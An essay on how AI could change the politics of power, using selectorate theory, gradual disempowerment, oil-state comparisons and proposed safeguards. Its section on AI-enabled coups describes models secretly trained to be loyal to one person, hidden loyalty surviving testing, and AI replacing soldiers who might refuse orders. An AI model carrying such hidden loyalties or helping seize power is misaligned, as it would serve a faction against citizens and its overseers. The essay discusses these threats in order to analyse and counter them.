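Selectorate theory explains why leaders look after some people and neglect others. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) defines the selectorate as everyone with some chance of becoming one of the leader's essential supporters, and the winning coalition as the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. After Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate for choosing the next king was 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, but the winning coalition was little more than the Republican Guard and Saddam's clan.

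Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as money or permission to take bribes, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as health care and the rule of law. The size of their coalition determines which is cheaper. The University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023) includes a simple model that illustrates this choice.

Suppose the selectorate has 1,000 people and the government has 2,000 to spend. A public good costs 100 and is worth 1 to each person. The leader can also pay supporters directly, and keeps any money left over. A challenger offers to provide the public good and divide the other 1,900 among a new coalition. Nobody knows who would be in it, so each person can expect 1.9 on average, plus 1 from the public good, for a total of 2.9. The leader has to match this total for each current supporter.

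| | Coalition of 500 | Coalition of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of paying every supporter 1 | 500 | 20 |
| Leader provides the public good for 100 | Yes | No |
| Total the leader must spend | 1,050 | 58 |
| Amount the leader keeps | 950 | 1,942 |
| Value to each supporter | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Value to everyone else | 1 | 0 |

When the coalition shrinks from 500 to 20, the public loses something worth ten times what it cost, even though the leader is no greedier. The remaining supporters are no worse off, so they have no reason to object. They also have more reason to stay loyal, because if they helped a challenger win, they would have only a 2% chance of a place in the new coalition, down from 50%.

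In the model, leaders keep the surplus for themselves. A fanatical leader could spend it on a war or on persecuting an out-group, and would have more money for either if the coalition were smaller.

There is evidence that governments with larger coalitions provide more public goods, but researchers disagree about how useful selectorate theory is. In 2008, Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone criticized the statistical method behind some of the main tests. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors accepted the criticism, but presented new tests and maintained that coalition size still mattered. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether the theory's main concepts are useful in autocracies without meaningful formal rules for replacing a leader. This is a serious problem for applying the theory to AI, because a ruler whose power came from controlling a model might have no identifiable selectorate.

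Time in office also matters, though less than the size of the coalition. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) found that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they hold power. It argues that new leaders don't know whom to trust and their supporters fear dismissal, so leaders must offer larger rewards to keep them loyal. Over time, leaders replace the people they distrust. Those who remain feel secure, accept smaller rewards and are more willing to suppress a revolt. If AI surveillance helped a new leader identify disloyal officials within weeks, this process could happen much faster.

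### Could AI replace the coalition?

A dictator's coalition usually includes the commanders and officials who could refuse to carry out orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a dictator would no longer need them if obedient AI performed the state's main functions. The coalition might then consist of the few people who could change or shut down the AI.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that the public could lose its influence even if nobody set out to seize power. Citizens influence governments openly, by voting and protesting, but also because governments need their work. A state that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a large army has a reason to give soldiers' families some rights. As AI replaces people, governments would lose these reasons in several areas:

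- **Taxes:** if most revenue came from AI companies' profits, a government would have less to lose by neglecting its citizens' education and health.
- **Force:** a government that mistreats the communities its police and soldiers come from risks a mutiny. With machines, it would not run that risk.
- **Administration and law:** officials and judges use discretion when they apply rules. AI could apply them without hesitation, and could make the law too complicated for most people to challenge.

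Competition would push governments to replace human officers and administrators with AI, because a country that kept them might fall behind one that did not. Elections could continue, but politicians would rely on AI for advice and for drafting and carrying out laws, and voters would have less and less influence over what happened.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that an ideology's dependence on people has limited how much harm it could do. A movement that destroyed its own followers would eventually run out of people to spread its ideas and carry out its orders. An ideology that AI systems could sustain would not have this limit.

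Oil states, which can pay for government without taxing their citizens much, are the closest existing comparison to a future in which governments live on taxes from AI. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes this comparison and says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have long provided citizens with subsidies and public jobs. Citizens there have little political power but are not destitute, so a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes can still choose to support them. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one.

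The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and concluded in 2011 that oil had not generally made them more authoritarian. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so comparing advanced AI to oil could understate what AI would do.

People would not all lose influence at the same rate. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a model in which a small elite that controls computing and its supply chain keeps its leverage over AI until the AI can almost do without that elite. The rest of the population has no such leverage. If this is right, the people best able to stop the process would be among the last to be harmed by it.

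Some insulation could come much earlier, without AI replacing anyone. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that AI could flood government agencies with more letters and comments than they can read. Even if each one were reasonable, officials could no longer treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer cares about an issue, because anyone could produce one in seconds. An official who wanted to follow public opinion would then find it harder to learn what it was.

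### AI-enabled coups

A small group could also use AI to take power suddenly. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They needed special forces to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, but officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. An army of obedient machines might have carried out the order.

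*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and the loyalty could persist as the military adopted the model or used it to build others. Or a few people could have sole access to an AI much more capable than anyone else's, and use it to plan a coup and attack opponents' computers.

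A coup by secretly loyal AI would not require popular support, a political party or even high office, so the public might have no warning that a fanatic was close to power. The hidden loyalty would have to survive testing, and the AI would have to work reliably in a crisis, when a single failure could expose the plot. The AI would also need control of enough weapons or essential infrastructure to carry out the coup, and no AI system has that control today.

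Davidson and colleagues propose training AI to refuse to help with coups, auditing models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems. An AI that refused an illegal order would be doing what the Soviet officers did in 1991. But someone would have to decide which orders were illegal. A president might claim that an emergency made an order lawful, and AI contracts that allow "any lawful use" do not specify who would judge that claim.

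### What could keep leaders dependent on others?

Rival elites are one obstacle to a takeover. Several companies have advanced models, American parties still alternate in power, and China and the United States watch each other closely. But rivals restrain one another only while none is far ahead, and their rivalry may do little to protect anyone else. England's barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta in 1215, but it mainly protected the barons and other free men, and many English people were not free. Modern elites that need votes have more reason to court the public than the barons did, though they could also use AI to manipulate it, as Kunievsky's model of cheap persuasion suggests.

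A legislature could keep leaders partly dependent on other people by requiring, for instance, human approval before AI used force or outside audits of military models. *Position* proposes a tax on the use of AI and argues that governments should adopt it early, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. The tax could support people who lose their jobs, but it would also give the government revenue that did not depend on their work. It would protect them better if they had a legal right to the proceeds that a later government could not easily remove.

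Wide access to AI would help people outside government defend themselves. Journalists could use it to search official records, and opposition parties to check a government's claims. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that easier coordination may make new kinds of democratic institution possible. But wide access would also help fanatics who hold no office. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and advanced AI might have helped them make a deadlier weapon. It may be safer to give courts, legislatures and independent auditors access to the most dangerous systems than to give it to everyone.

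The public can also obstruct the process while it is under way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment for their shared assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Mass layoffs could interrupt that progress, because people who lost their jobs could still vote. Americans have already used local ballots to block data centers.

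This power is probably greatest now, while governments and companies still need most people's work. Kulveit and colleagues note that labor has received about 60% of American national income for over a century. If that share began to fall quickly, general strikes and refusals to pay taxes or serve in the army would become less threatening each year. Voters who want a law requiring human control over police and soldiers would have a better chance of getting it before those jobs disappear.
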